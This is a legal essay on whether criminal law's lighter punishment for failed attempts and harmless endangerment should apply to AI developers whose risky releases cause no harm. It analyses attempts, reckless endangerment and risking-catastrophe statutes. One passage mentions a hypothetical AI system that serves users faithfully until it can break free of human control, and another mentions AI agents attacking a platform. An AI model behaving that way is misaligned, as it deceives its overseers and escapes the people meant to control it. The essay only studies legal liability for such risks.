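# Attempted and Completed Crimes as a Precedent for Punishing AI Risks That Never Materialized

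## The question and the terms it needs

Courts in most countries punish a failed attempt at a crime less than a completed one, and often do not punish dangerous conduct at all if nobody gets hurt. In *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*, Kadish (1994) called this the harm doctrine and found it almost everywhere in Western law, though he thought nobody had given a good reason for it. A plainer name is the outcome discount, meaning the lighter punishment an offender gets when the harm they intended or risked does not happen. Judges and legislatures developed the discount with stabbings, shootings and reckless driving in mind. It would also apply to a company that released an AI system knowing it might cause a disaster, if the disaster never happened.

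Imagine three developers, A, B and C. Each trains the same AI system, takes the same precautions and releases it, and each believes there is a 1 in 100 chance that the system will cause mass deaths. Then:

1. A's system causes mass deaths.
2. B's system causes a contained incident. It damages some files and costs another company a few days of repairs.
3. C's system does nothing that anyone notices.

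What can a court punish A, B and C for, and how severely? They did the same thing with the same knowledge. Suppose their outcomes differed only because of the instructions users happened to give the system in its first month, which no developer controlled. The uncontrolled part of an outcome is called outcome luck, and philosophers debate its bearing on blame under the name of moral luck.

B's position is the least hypothetical, since the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a July 2026 attack by agents running on experimental OpenAI models against Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. C's position requires stipulating that nothing goes wrong later, though in practice nobody could be sure of that. In the magazine Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes a system that might serve its users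 faithfully until it detected an opportunity to break free of human control. With such a system, a developer who appears to be in C's position today could turn out to be in A's.

### Four levels of fault

Whether the three developers committed any crime depends in part on their state of mind. Much of the American legal vocabulary for states of mind comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), the annotated text of a model statute the Institute adopted in 1962. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its director, Herbert Wechsler, counted thirty-four new state codes that the model statute had influenced. A "person" under the Code can be a corporation, so a developer here may be a company as well as the people who run it.

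There are four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A roofer who throws old tiles into the street and hits a passer-by could have acted with any of them. The roofer acts with purpose if the aim is to hit someone, and with knowledge if the aim is only to clear the roof but the roofer realizes that the street is so crowded that a hit is practically certain. The roofer is reckless if they know that people sometimes walk past and throw without looking. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and the disregard must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The roofer is negligent if they never think about passers-by, although any reasonable person on that roof would have.

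A, B and C did not want anyone to die, so they did not act with purpose. They did not act with knowledge either, because a 1 in 100 chance is far from practical certainty. And they were not merely negligent, because they had estimated the risk. That leaves recklessness, and whether it applies depends on two words in the definition.

One term is "substantial", for which the Code sets no minimum probability. It focuses on the "nature and degree" of the risk, so a severe possible harm can presumably count even when its odds are low. A 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people is plainly worth considering, even though the same chance of scratching a parked car hardly is.

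"Unjustifiable" is harder. A developer could argue that the system's benefits, such as those to medicine, were worth the risk, or that a less careful rival was about to release something similar. If a jury accepted this, none of the three developers would be convicted of recklessness, not even A, and the deaths would be considered an accident. The comparison between A, B and C therefore matters only if the risk was unjustifiable, so I assume from here on that it was.

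### Result crimes, attempts and endangerment

Every crime has elements, the facts a prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. The American Law Institute sorts them into conduct, attendant circumstances and results. In an old-fashioned burglary statute, for instance, breaking in is conduct, and the fact that it happened at night is an attendant circumstance.

A result crime is one that exists only if a certain harm occurs. The reckless roofer may be guilty of criminal damage if the tile smashes a windscreen, but not if it lands a foot to the left and damages nothing. Cahill (2007) notes in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* that only a minority of offences require a result, and gives homicide, personal injury and the destruction of property as examples. But these are the offences that would be relevant to an AI disaster. Under the Code's homicide article, which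 Open Casebook reproduces, a person commits criminal homicide by causing another's death at any of the four levels of fault. A has done so recklessly, which is manslaughter, and could be murder if a jury found extreme indifference to human life.

B and C have killed nobody, so homicide law does not apply to them. B may have committed a minor result crime by damaging property, but a conviction for that would punish B only for the damaged files, not for the 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths.

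An attempt is the crime of trying, with intent, to commit another crime and failing. The roofer who aims at the foreman and misses has attempted to injure him. C is not an attempted killer in this sense. Under the Code, someone who has done everything they meant to do is guilty of attempting a result crime only if they acted to cause the result or believing that it would follow, and C thought it 99 percent likely that it would not. Cahill thinks the case for a crime of attempted *reckless* homicide is better than its reputation, but nearly every American court to consider the idea has rejected it, with Colorado the exception.

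Endangerment is a crime of exposing others to danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A roofer who throws a tile down without looking has endangered people in this sense, even if it lands on an empty pavement. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the philosopher Antony Duff contrasts such conduct with attacks, such as shooting at someone to injure them. An attacker who hurts nobody has failed, whereas someone who endangers others without hurting them has usually got the outcome they hoped for.

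Endangerment is therefore the natural charge against C, but not every jurisdiction has a general offence of this kind. Cahill counted twenty-four American states with a general offence of reckless endangerment in 2007. Elsewhere, a prosecutor would need a narrower offence, such as those for dangerous driving, and might not find one that covers releasing software.

The word "danger" also raises a problem. C's belief that there was a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths determines C's level of fault, but not whether anyone was in danger. C's lawyer will certainly argue, perhaps correctly, that the system was never going to hurt anyone, given the users it happened to get. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues more generally that the usual understanding of risk as a matter of probability cannot account for most endangerment offences, including most of those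 modelled on the Code. Some legislatures have avoided part of the problem through their choice of wording. Cahill found five states that follow the Code in covering conduct that "may place" another person in danger, so a prosecutor there need not show that anyone actually was in danger.

### Culpability and desert

Culpability is how blameworthy a person is for what they chose, knew and intended. A guest who throws your vase at the wall is more culpable than one who knocks it over while dancing on the table, and a guest who trips on the rug may not be culpable at all, even though the vase is equally broken in all three cases. By this definition, A, B and C are equally culpable.

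Desert is the punishment a person merits, apart from any good the punishment does. Sending a shoplifter to prison for ten years might deter many other shoplifters, but it would still be far more punishment than she deserved.

Much of the disagreement over the outcome discount is about how culpability relates to desert. Kadish holds that what people deserve depends on what they chose to do, not on chance events after the choice. On that view, equal culpability means equal desert, so A deserves no more than C. Defenders of the discount can accept the same facts about the example and still think A deserves more for actually having killed people, even though A chose nothing that C did not also choose.

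### Liability and grading

The cases of B and C raise two questions. The first is liability, or whether a court may punish them at all. The second is grading, or whether a court that may punish them should punish them as much as A. People often treat these as one question, but someone could think that a court may punish C and should give C only a fraction of A's sentence.

Kadish recounts a case that isolates the question of grading. A man stabbed his son in anger, pleaded guilty to aggravated battery (which Kadish treats as a stand-in for attempted murder) and was paroled after several months of a two-year sentence. Three months later the son, who had been in hospital since the attack, got worse and died. The prosecutor then charged the father with murder, which carried life imprisonment or the death penalty. The father had done nothing further in the meantime. He was already guilty of a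 serious crime, and his son's death changed only how serious it was.

When conduct is reckless, the outcome can decide whether it is a crime at all. Kadish gives the example of Malone, who played Russian roulette with a friend. They loaded a revolver with a single bullet, and each in turn spun the chamber, aimed at the other and pulled the trigger. Malone's shot killed the friend, and a Pennsylvania court convicted him of second-degree murder. Kadish points out that if the bullet had been in another chamber, Malone might have faced a firearms charge with a far lighter penalty. Without a suitable statute he would have faced no charge, because recklessly endangering someone was traditionally not a crime outside particular settings such as driving. Some states have since closed part of this gap by making reckless endangerment a general offence.

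Scholars have written far more about grading than about liability for harmless risks. In a footnote that he calls "just a sample", Kadish lists fifteen works on the outcome discount, the oldest from 1968 and the newest from 1990. He also quotes the German scholar Björn Burkhardt, who concluded in 1986 that two hundred years of argument had made little progress. Kadish's correction was that Burkhardt should have said two thousand, because Plato had already tried to explain why a failed killer should get a lighter punishment. (Plato's answer was gratitude to the gods.)

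It makes sense that debate about attempts focuses on grading, because almost everybody agrees that a person who shoots at a neighbour and misses should be punishable, which leaves the question of how severely. Endangerment has had no comparable treatment. Cahill was surprised to find barely any discussion of what the general reckless endangerment offence covers, even though about half the states had one at the time.

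For C, whether the conduct is a crime matters more than how severely the crime is graded. Even if critics of the discount are right that harmless conduct deserves the same punishment as harmful conduct, a court cannot punish C unless a statute makes its conduct a crime. Without such a statute, C in effect receives a 100 percent discount. Even a reform aimed at AI companies may not cover C. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence in response to recent intrusions by AI agents into other companies' systems, but would still require the prosecution to prove harm above a threshold set by statute. B might meet that threshold, but C could not because it caused no harm.

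### Why A may never stand trial

The grading question uses A's sentence as its standard, but quite possibly no court will ever pass that sentence. The more ordinary obstacle is financial. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he calls such risks uninsurable, meaning that damages matching the harm would be too large to enforce in practice.

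Weil writes about civil lawsuits, but criminal fines have the same limit. A company that has just killed a great many people may well be bankrupt before its trial begins, and a fine would then mostly come out of the money its victims could recover. The people who ran the company could still go to prison, but only if there are police to arrest them and a judge to try them. The catastrophes Weil has in mind range up to human extinction, and a country's courts would stop working at some point short of that.

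The only developers who ever come before a court may therefore be ones like B and C. A judge deciding whether to punish an attempted murderer as severely as a murderer can look up the sentences murderers receive, but a judge comparing C with A would have to imagine a sentence that nobody has served and perhaps nobody could.

If the 1 in 100 estimate is right, on average ninety-nine of every hundred developers who take this risk will end up like B or C. But if a hundred developers take it and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. A legal system that waits for deaths before it punishes anyone would let the ninety-nine go, and the catastrophe might leave it unable to try the hundredth. How much deterrence the law loses if A can't be tried is a separate calculation.

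## How the law grades failed attempts

Legislators have more experience grading attempts than grading any other conduct that causes no harm. Common-law judges treated every attempt as a misdemeanor, however serious the crime attempted. Modern American codes base the penalty on the crime attempted, and most set it lower than the penalty for the completed crime.

California halves the prison term for a failed attempt under section 664 of its Penal Code, which FindLaw reproduces, so an offender who would have got six years for the completed crime gets three. A life sentence can't be halved, so the section sets separate terms for the gravest crimes. Attempted premeditated murder carries life with the possibility of parole, and an attempt at any other crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison or death carries five, seven or nine years.

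The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #13* (2017) lists 36 American jurisdictions that punish most attempts less than the completed crime, and 14 that set the same maximum for both. The list of 14 includes Wyoming twice, so the true number is probably 13. Many of the 36 lower an attempt by one grade of felony, which reduces the maximum sentence more in some states than in others. In Oregon, it can cut a 20-year maximum to 10 years, while in Arizona it can cut a first offender's maximum from 10 years to 7.

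The Commission found no consistent principle in the District of Columbia's rules for punishing attempts. Attempted first-degree theft carried at most 180 days, against ten years for the completed theft, while attempted drug dealing carried the same maximum as drug dealing. The D.C. Council set the 180-day limit in 1994 to relieve crowded court calendars by having judges try more cases without juries, a reason that has little to do with what thieves deserve. The Commission proposed that attempts generally carry half the maximum sentence for the completed crime, but Congress blocked the resulting code in 2023.

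Federal law is harsher. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2020), an attempt almost always carries the same penalties as the completed offence, although the sentencing guidelines may reduce the sentence for attempts at the most serious crimes.

### The Model Penal Code's exception

Section 5.05 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code also generally gives an attempt the same grade as the completed crime, but it treats an attempted first-degree felony as a second-degree felony. The ordinary maximum sentence is life for a first-degree felony and ten years for a second-degree felony. An arsonist whose match goes out therefore faces the same ten-year maximum as one who sets the building on fire, but a poisoner whose victim survives faces a maximum of ten years instead of life.

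Why make an exception for the worst crimes? The Commission quotes the explanation that Herbert Wechsler and his colleagues gave in 1961. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a sentence is meant to deal with a dangerous person, it should hardly matter whether the plan succeeded, because the person is about as dangerous either way.
2. The only good reason to distinguish success from failure would therefore be to deter other people.
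3. Someone who tries to commit murder has already ignored the penalty for murder, so a severe penalty for failing is unlikely to add much deterrence.
4. The law can therefore spare failed offenders its heaviest sentences at little cost.

This is an argument for economy, and it does not imply that a failed poisoner *deserves* less punishment than a successful one. The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson, whom the Commission also quotes, suspects the drafters had a further motive. He notes that they tended to compromise on crimes such as homicide and causing catastrophe, where ignoring results would have caused the most public protest. Both explanations could be true.

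The third step does not work for A, B and C. A poisoner expects the victim to die, so the penalty for murder is the one that matters to the poisoner's decision. C thought it 99 percent likely that nobody would die, and could have gone ahead without giving much weight to the penalty for mass deaths. A penalty that applied even if nothing happened could make a large difference to C's decision.

Few legislatures accepted even the Code's partial equality. Nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions have codes based on it, but Robinson found in 1994 that fewer than 30 percent of those had adopted its grading rule for attempts or a similar one.

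### Equal maximums in Europe

In England, an attempt generally carries the same maximum sentence as the completed offence. But a life sentence is mandatory for murder, while it is only the maximum for attempted murder.

Section 23 of the German Criminal Code allows, but does not require, judges to punish an attempt more leniently than the completed offence. If they do, section 49 lowers the maximum fixed prison term to three-quarters of the usual maximum and replaces a mandatory life sentence with a term of at least three years. French law has no special reduction for attempts. Under Article 121-4 of the French Penal Code, a person who attempts a serious crime is a perpetrator of that crime and faces the same maximum sentence as someone who completes it.

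For murder, the maximums compare as follows, with ranges where the law fixes them:

| Law | Murder | Attempted murder |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Life, or death where a state keeps it | 10 years |
| California, premeditated | Death or life | Life with the possibility of parole |
| California, not premeditated | 15 years to life | 5, 7 or 9 years |
| District of Columbia, 2017 | Life | 5 years, or 15 if the attempt amounted to an assault |
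| England | Life (mandatory) | Life |
| Germany | Life (mandatory) | Life, or 3 to 15 years if the court mitigates |
| France | 30 years, or life if premeditated | The same |

Attempts draw lighter punishment in practice than completed crimes, even where the legislature has set similar penalties, according to a remark by Omri Ben-Shahar and Alon Harel that the Commission cites. They rely on a textbook by the English scholar Glanville Williams. So a country can have an outcome discount that its statutes do not mention, because judges apply it when they choose a sentence below the maximum.

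### When the harm arrives late

The lighter punishment for a failed attempt is also provisional. The father who stabbed his son was charged with murder when the son died months later, a charge Kadish calls "quite within the law". The US Supreme Court had allowed such prosecutions since 1912, on the ground that a homicide does not exist until the victim dies. The traditional law of murder required the victim to die within a year and a day of the injury, but Kadish cites this as an example of a rule that changed conditions had made anomalous.

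Schulhofer's *Harm and Punishment* illustrates the same dependence on results with a man who attacks his wife, intending to kill her. If she escapes unhurt, he is guilty of attempted murder and assault. If he injures her, he has also committed battery, and some especially serious injuries make the crime mayhem. If she dies, he is guilty of murder. Schulhofer points out that the difference may depend on how quickly the neighbours or the police arrive.

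A developer could be in the father's position for years. If C releases its system in January and the system kills people the following November, C becomes liable for homicide then, even though it made its only relevant decision ten months earlier. A prosecutor would still have to show that the release caused the deaths, which may be harder after other people have spent ten months instructing and modifying the system than after a stabbing.

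### Weapons of mass destruction

For some crimes of mass harm, the discount for failed attempts almost disappears. The federal statute on weapons of mass destruction (18 U.S.C. 2332a, in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) applies to anyone who "uses, threatens, or attempts or conspires to use" such a weapon without lawful authority. The penalty is imprisonment for any term of years or for life. If someone dies, the death penalty is also available, but the possible prison terms stay the same. Someone whose bomb fails to go off can therefore get the same life sentence as someone whose bomb kills a crowd, though a judge who thinks the failed bomber deserves less can choose a shorter term.

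Two other jurisdictions have similar exceptions. When the Commission wrote, an attempt to use a weapon of mass destruction in the District of Columbia carried up to 30 years in prison, six times the ordinary maximum for attempted murder there. In New York, most attempts at a class A-I felony, the highest class, are graded as class B felonies. But attempted first-degree use of a chemical or biological weapon stays in class A-I, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 110.05*.

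The size of the possible harm may not explain why legislators abandon the discount for some attempts. The New York list also keeps attempted first-degree drug sales in class A-I, so legislators may just remove the discount from whatever they most want to stamp out. The Model Penal Code does the opposite and allows a discount *only* for the gravest crimes. Still, anyone who thinks C should face the same maximum as A can cite 2332a as a precedent for ignoring the outcome when thousands of lives are at stake. The objection is that the failed bomber was trying to use the weapon, while C was trying to release a product.

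### Impossible attempts

The law may not punish an attempt at all if it could never have succeeded. In one of Kadish's examples, hunters out of season shot at a straw dummy that they mistook for a deer because a game warden had fitted it with reflectors for eyes. A Missouri court held that this was not an attempt to take a deer. In another example, Sherlock Holmes puts a paper cutout of himself on a revolving phonograph in front of a lamp, and Professor Moriarty shoots at its shadow, thinking it is Holmes. Under the traditional doctrine of impossibility, Moriarty has committed no attempt either, since shooting a shadow could not have killed anyone.

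Most jurisdictions now reject this doctrine, and Kadish already called it a minority view in 1994. Under the Model Penal Code, a court considers the circumstances as the offender believed them to be. Moriarty believed he was shooting at Holmes, so he is guilty of attempted murder. The Congressional Research Service finds that impossibility is no real obstacle to a federal conviction.

English judges took longer to accept the change. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person may be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible. But in 1985 the House of Lords ruled in favour of a woman who had bought goods she believed were stolen, because they might not have been stolen. Glanville Williams responded with an article accusing the judges of "subverting an Act of Parliament". In 1986 the House of Lords overruled its earlier decision in the case of a man who thought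 he was dealing in illegal drugs but had only harmless vegetable matter.

Courts can still be lenient when the method is absurd. Kadish accepts that someone who tries to open a safe with incantations may warrant a different response. The Code lets a judge reduce the grade of an attempt, or in extreme cases dismiss the charge, if the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the person endangers the public. German law has a similar provision for attempts based on gross ignorance.

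The argument that C's system was never going to hurt anyone resembles Moriarty's defence. If C were charged with an attempt, that argument would probably fail, because the court would look at what C believed. But Moriarty was mistaken only about the shadow. He wanted to kill Holmes and would presumably try again. C never wanted to kill anyone, so if it was also wrong about the danger, it can be blamed only for its willingness to take a risk it thought existed.

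### Why taking a risk is not an attempt

Intent is the larger obstacle to treating C as a failed killer. Section 21a of California's Penal Code, which Fresno State reproduces, requires "a specific intent to commit the crime". C hoped the release would go well, which is ordinarily inconsistent with attempting to kill anyone.

The Model Penal Code is a little broader, because it also covers someone who believes the result will follow without wanting it to. Suppose a fourth developer is convinced that the same system will kill thousands of people, and releases it anyway for the revenue. Even if the deaths somehow do not occur, that developer has attempted murder under the Code. The Code does not specify how likely a person must think the deaths are to count as believing they will happen. A prosecutor could at least argue that a developer who estimated the chance at 60 percent had that belief,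 but would have no such argument against one who estimated it at 1 percent.

Recklessness has a small place in the Code's law of attempt. When it is enough for an attendant circumstance of the completed crime, it is also enough for that circumstance in an attempt. If a statute made it a crime to release an AI system while reckless about whether it was unsafe, releasing the system would be the conduct and its being unsafe would be a circumstance, so the crime would require no result. A developer whose launch failed because of a power cut could then be guilty of an attempt to release an unsafe system, but not of an attempt to kill. C would be guilty of the completed crime.

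Without a statute of that kind, a court cannot use California's one-half rule to calculate C's sentence. But the argument about luck carries over from attempts to AI developers. Two people may fire at the same target with the same intent, and one may kill while the other misses only because of a gust of wind. User instructions made the same kind of difference between A and C. Kadish's objection to letting luck decide the punishment applies whether or not the offender wanted the harm.

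The comparison holds only for attempts in which the offender has finished acting. Section 664 gives the same reduction to someone who tries and fails as to someone the police intercept beforehand, who might have changed their mind. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect that an intercepted offender had not fully decided to commit the crime. Surveys by Robinson and John Darley, which the Commission cites, support this reading in part. Respondents reduced liability by about 1.7 grades for an offender who had done everything necessary and failed by chance, and apparently by more for one who was stopped earlier. C had already released the system, so C should be compared with the person who fired and missed.

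## How the law grades dangerous conduct that harms no one

A, B and C took a risk that they hoped would cause no harm, so crimes of endangerment fit them better than attempts do. The outcome discount for these crimes varies widely. In some places the maximum sentence for reckless conduct that hurts nobody is less than a tenth of the maximum for killing someone by the same conduct, while in others the maximum is the same whether or not anyone gets hurt.

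### Reckless endangerment and manslaughter

Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Under section 210.3, a person who kills someone recklessly commits manslaughter, which Open Casebook gives as a second-degree felony. The required state of mind is the same for both crimes:

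| | Reckless endangerment | Manslaughter |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| Conduct | Anything that endangers or may endanger someone | Anything that causes a death |
| Result | None needed | A death |
| Maximum prison term | 1 year | 10 years |
| Ordinary maximum fine | $1,000 | $10,000 |

A death therefore makes the maximum sentence ten times longer. If the jury also finds extreme indifference to human life, the crime is murder and the maximum is life in prison, as the textbook chapter *Criminal Homicide* explains.

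This is hard to reconcile with the Code's reason for grading most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, which is that failure does not make an offender less dangerous. Kadish makes the same point about recklessness, arguing that a Russian roulette player is just as dangerous when the bullet is in another chamber.

Schulhofer points out that a driver who never notices a pedestrian and kills him can get five times the sentence of a driver who sees the pedestrian, takes the risk anyway and just misses. The Code makes negligent killing a third-degree felony, with a maximum sentence of five years. Reckless conduct ordinarily remains a misdemeanor even if it causes a serious injury, so most of the difference in punishment depends on whether somebody dies.

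Fines work differently, which matters because a company can't go to prison. The American Law Institute allows a judge to exceed the ordinary maximum fine, up to double what the offender gained from the crime. That limit doesn't depend on the harm, and it could even be higher for C than for A, since customers would presumably keep paying for C's system and stop paying for A's.

States differ in how much more severely they punish recklessness when it causes a death. In New York, reckless endangerment is ordinarily a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of 364 days. The New York State Senate's *Manslaughter in the second degree* classifies recklessly causing a death as a class C felony, which carries a maximum of 15 years. The gap is much smaller in Maryland, where the maximum is five years for reckless endangerment and ten for manslaughter.

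States also differ in how much danger a prosecutor must prove. Cahill found that the most common wording, used in ten states, requires a "substantial risk" of serious injury. C could argue that a 1 in 100 risk is not substantial. That argument would be weaker in Connecticut and Illinois, which require only a risk of some injury, and in North Dakota, where the statute provides that "there is risk if the potential for harm exists".

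Actual sentences for manslaughter may be well below the maximum. Schulhofer cites a study of 59 people convicted of involuntary manslaughter in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952. Most went to prison, but only 15 percent got two years or more. He warns that the figures are imprecise, partly because some of the most reckless killers may have been convicted of murder instead. He also cites Welansky, who got 12 to 15 years at hard labor after his disregard of a fire hazard led to several hundred deaths.

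### One release, thousands of people in danger

A single decision to release an AI system could endanger thousands of people, and courts would have to decide whether that was one crime or thousands. Cahill calls this the "count-counting problem" and finds that courts have not settled it. A New York appellate court allowed only one count for a single act, however many people it endangered, because the conduct was what made the act a crime. In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged a driver who fell asleep at the wheel with 23 counts, one for each person in his van.

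The answer could matter more than the maximum for each count. Maryland police charged a student with 20 counts of reckless endangerment for setting fire to Halloween decorations on the door of a classroom with 20 students inside. At five years a count, two consecutive sentences would match the state's maximum for manslaughter. A would face a separate manslaughter count for every death, so A's theoretical total would still be higher than C's. But once both totals exceed a human lifetime, the gap makes little practical difference to the people who run the companies.

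### Malone's three pulls of the trigger

In the 1946 case of Malone, the same act was harmless the first two times and fatal the third. According to Quimbee's summary, *Commonwealth v. Malone*, 17-year-old Malone held a gun against the side of his 13-year-old friend, William Long, and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Kadish instead describes two friends taking turns with a revolver. The court sentenced Malone to five to ten years for murder, according to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*.

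If Long had walked away after the second pull, Malone would already have risked killing him twice, but Pennsylvania had no general crime of reckless endangerment at the time. It has one now, with a maximum sentence of two years. If the gun fired and killed Long today, Malone's crime would be third-degree murder, with a maximum of 40 years. Pennsylvania can now punish the same conduct when no one is hurt, but the maximum sentence is 95 percent lower than when the victim dies.

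Malone testified that he had loaded the gun so that it would not fire. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court still put the chance of a shot at 60 percent or more, because he had pulled the trigger three times on a five-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet.

Malone endangered one person. If every shot at that range is fatal, conduct like his causes 0.6 deaths on average. C's estimate was only 1 in 100, but a 1 in 100 chance of killing a thousand people causes ten deaths on average. C's lawyers would presumably argue that such a low probability showed nothing like Malone's indifference to life. Someone who thinks the Malone verdict was right because of the probability alone would have to explain why the number of potential victims doesn't matter.

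### Risking a catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code also covers dangers to many people at once. It applies to anyone who causes a catastrophe by fire, flood, poison gas or similar means, and separately to anyone who recklessly creates a risk of one. The drafters based it on European laws against creating a "common danger". They used fire as their model because ordinary people know to handle it with special caution, and they noted that new technology had created similar dangers, such as radioactive material.

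Pennsylvania and New Jersey have adapted the Code's provision differently. Pennsylvania kept most of the wording but raised the penalties. Under section 3302 of the Pennsylvania Statutes, *Causing or risking catastrophe*, a person commits a felony if he "recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe" using fire, explosives or other dangerous means. New Jersey dropped the word "catastrophe". Section 2C:17-2 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024), applies to anyone who recklessly creates such a risk, "even if no such injury or damage occurs".

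The maximum prison terms are:

| Law | Causing it knowingly | Causing it recklessly | Recklessly risking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Pennsylvania | 20 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| New Jersey, in general | 10 years | 5 years | 18 months |
| New Jersey, risk from hazardous materials | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years, or 10 if the handling broke a safety rule |

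Pennsylvania's discount is only 30 percent, compared with 80 percent in the Code. New Jersey has reversed the discount for some hazardous materials. A warehouse owner who recklessly endangers a neighbourhood by storing chemicals illegally faces up to ten years in prison even if nothing happens, while recklessly causing widespread injury carries a maximum of only five. This may be a drafting accident, since the legislature added the higher grades for hazardous materials to an existing statute. Still, legislators have been willing to punish some risks severely without waiting for harm.

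In New Jersey, the harm at stake must also include serious injury to at least five people, or damage to at least five homes or to a building that would normally hold at least 25 people. The damage to B's files would fall far short of that. But B and C both risked mass deaths, so they would be in the same position on a charge of risking widespread injury.

### Fire, waste and a collapsing pier

Pennsylvania's courts have had to decide what counts as risking a catastrophe. The earliest leading case, *Commonwealth v. Hughes* (Justice Nix, 1976), arose from a 1973 fire at a Philadelphia ink factory. An employee spilled half a gallon of flammable solvent, lit a cigarette against company rules and threw the match on the floor. Two people died. The court took "catastrophe" to mean widespread injury or damage, and rejected the argument that the statute was too vague. In a later case about acetone,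 which the statute doesn't list, Judge Wieand quoted *Hughes* as requiring that the substance, if mishandled, could cause "widespread devastation".

The case closest to C's involves a catastrophe that did not happen. Elmo Scatena and his two sons ran a service station in Pittston and took money to pour industrial waste down a hole into an abandoned mine. Over about a year they dumped hundreds of thousands of gallons, including at least 66,000 gallons of cyanide waste. In July 1979 the waste began to leak into the Susquehanna River, leaving an oily sheen from bank to bank for 35 miles. State workers contained most of the waste.

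In *Commonwealth v. Scatena*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that the Scatenas were guilty even though the state had prevented a disaster. Justice Larsen (1985) wrote that the averted catastrophe was "of no moment" to a charge of risking one. He compared the Scatenas to a driver who speeds through a red light in a bus full of schoolchildren and happens not to hit anything. In his view, neither case required an expert to prove the danger.

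The dissenters, who included Nix, thought the prosecution had proved that the conduct was outrageous but not that it could have caused a catastrophe. They imagined someone dropping a lit match on the marble floor of a skyscraper, where it will not burn the building down if nothing flammable is nearby. The prosecution had not shown that the waste killed a single fish, or that Danville's water system would have failed to filter it.

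I think the dissenters' objection would be stronger in C's case than it was in the Scatenas'. Most people can see why cyanide shouldn't be in a river, but jurors have no comparable experience with AI systems. Even under Larsen's approach, a prosecutor would probably need experts to show that C's system could have caused mass deaths.

The sentences for risking a catastrophe in *Scatena* were also much lighter than the statute allowed. Elmo Scatena got five years of probation and a $5,000 fine, and each son got a year of probation and a $2,500 fine. Their punishment for breaking water-pollution rules was far heavier, with 11 to 22 months in prison and a $195,000 fine for the father and a $127,500 fine for each son.

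The collapse of Pier 34 in Philadelphia tested a different part of the statute. Michael Asbell and Eli Karetny ran a nightclub on the pier, and engineers had warned them for years that it was moving. They rejected a full rebuild as too expensive. On the morning of May 18, 2000, an engineer told them that the pier would probably collapse between eight and nine that evening. Karetny had employees cover the openings with steel plates, a rug and flowerpots, and the club opened. The pier fell into the river at about eight o'clock, killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

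Prosecutors charged both men with involuntary manslaughter, reckless endangerment and risking a catastrophe, among other crimes. The lower courts threw out the catastrophe charge because the men had only failed to stop an old pier from collapsing and had not used any of the dangerous means listed in the statute. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court restored the charge. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny*, Justice Castille (2005) reasoned that the men had done more than neglect the pier, because they had advertised the club, kept it open and hidden the cracks. He also held that the means need not be listed in the statute or dangerous in themselves, as long as they could cause a catastrophe.

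The court ruled before trial, so it decided only that a jury could hear the charge. Soteropoulos (2005) reported in *Felonies restored in pier collapse* that the restored charges of risking a catastrophe and conspiracy carried up to seven years each, or 14 together. Involuntary manslaughter is ordinarily a misdemeanor in Pennsylvania, with a maximum of five years. The most serious charges the men faced were therefore for creating a risk, even though three people had died.

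### Could software be a dangerous means?

The statutes were written for physical dangers, but some may be broad enough to include software. Pennsylvania's list ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Asbell and Karetny argued that this phrase should cover only things similar to the fires and floods earlier in the list, but Castille rejected the argument. If keeping a nightclub open can be a means of risking catastrophe, releasing a dangerous AI system could be one too. The main counterargument is that these cases all involved physical danger, and a court might hesitate to extend a criminal statute so far beyond them.

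A prosecutor would have an easier case in New Jersey, where the offence of recklessly risking widespread injury is not limited to listed means of creating the risk. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (New Jersey Courts, 2005), the prosecution has to prove only that the defendant recklessly created the risk.

Other states have narrower wording. The Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* covers poison, viruses, biological agents and any similar "force or substance". "Virus" here presumably means a biological one. Missouri's statute, reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, covers a dangerous force or substance that is "difficult to confine". An AI system that copied itself between computers might be difficult to confine, but software isn't a substance and is hardly a force in the ordinary sense. Missouri's statute would not apply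 to C anyway, because it requires knowingly causing a catastrophe.

### When the risk is the whole crime

British workplace law goes further than any of these statutes. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their business, as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer who fails to do so commits a crime even if nobody gets hurt. The maximum penalty is an unlimited fine, or two years in prison for an individual, and it stays the same if somebody dies.

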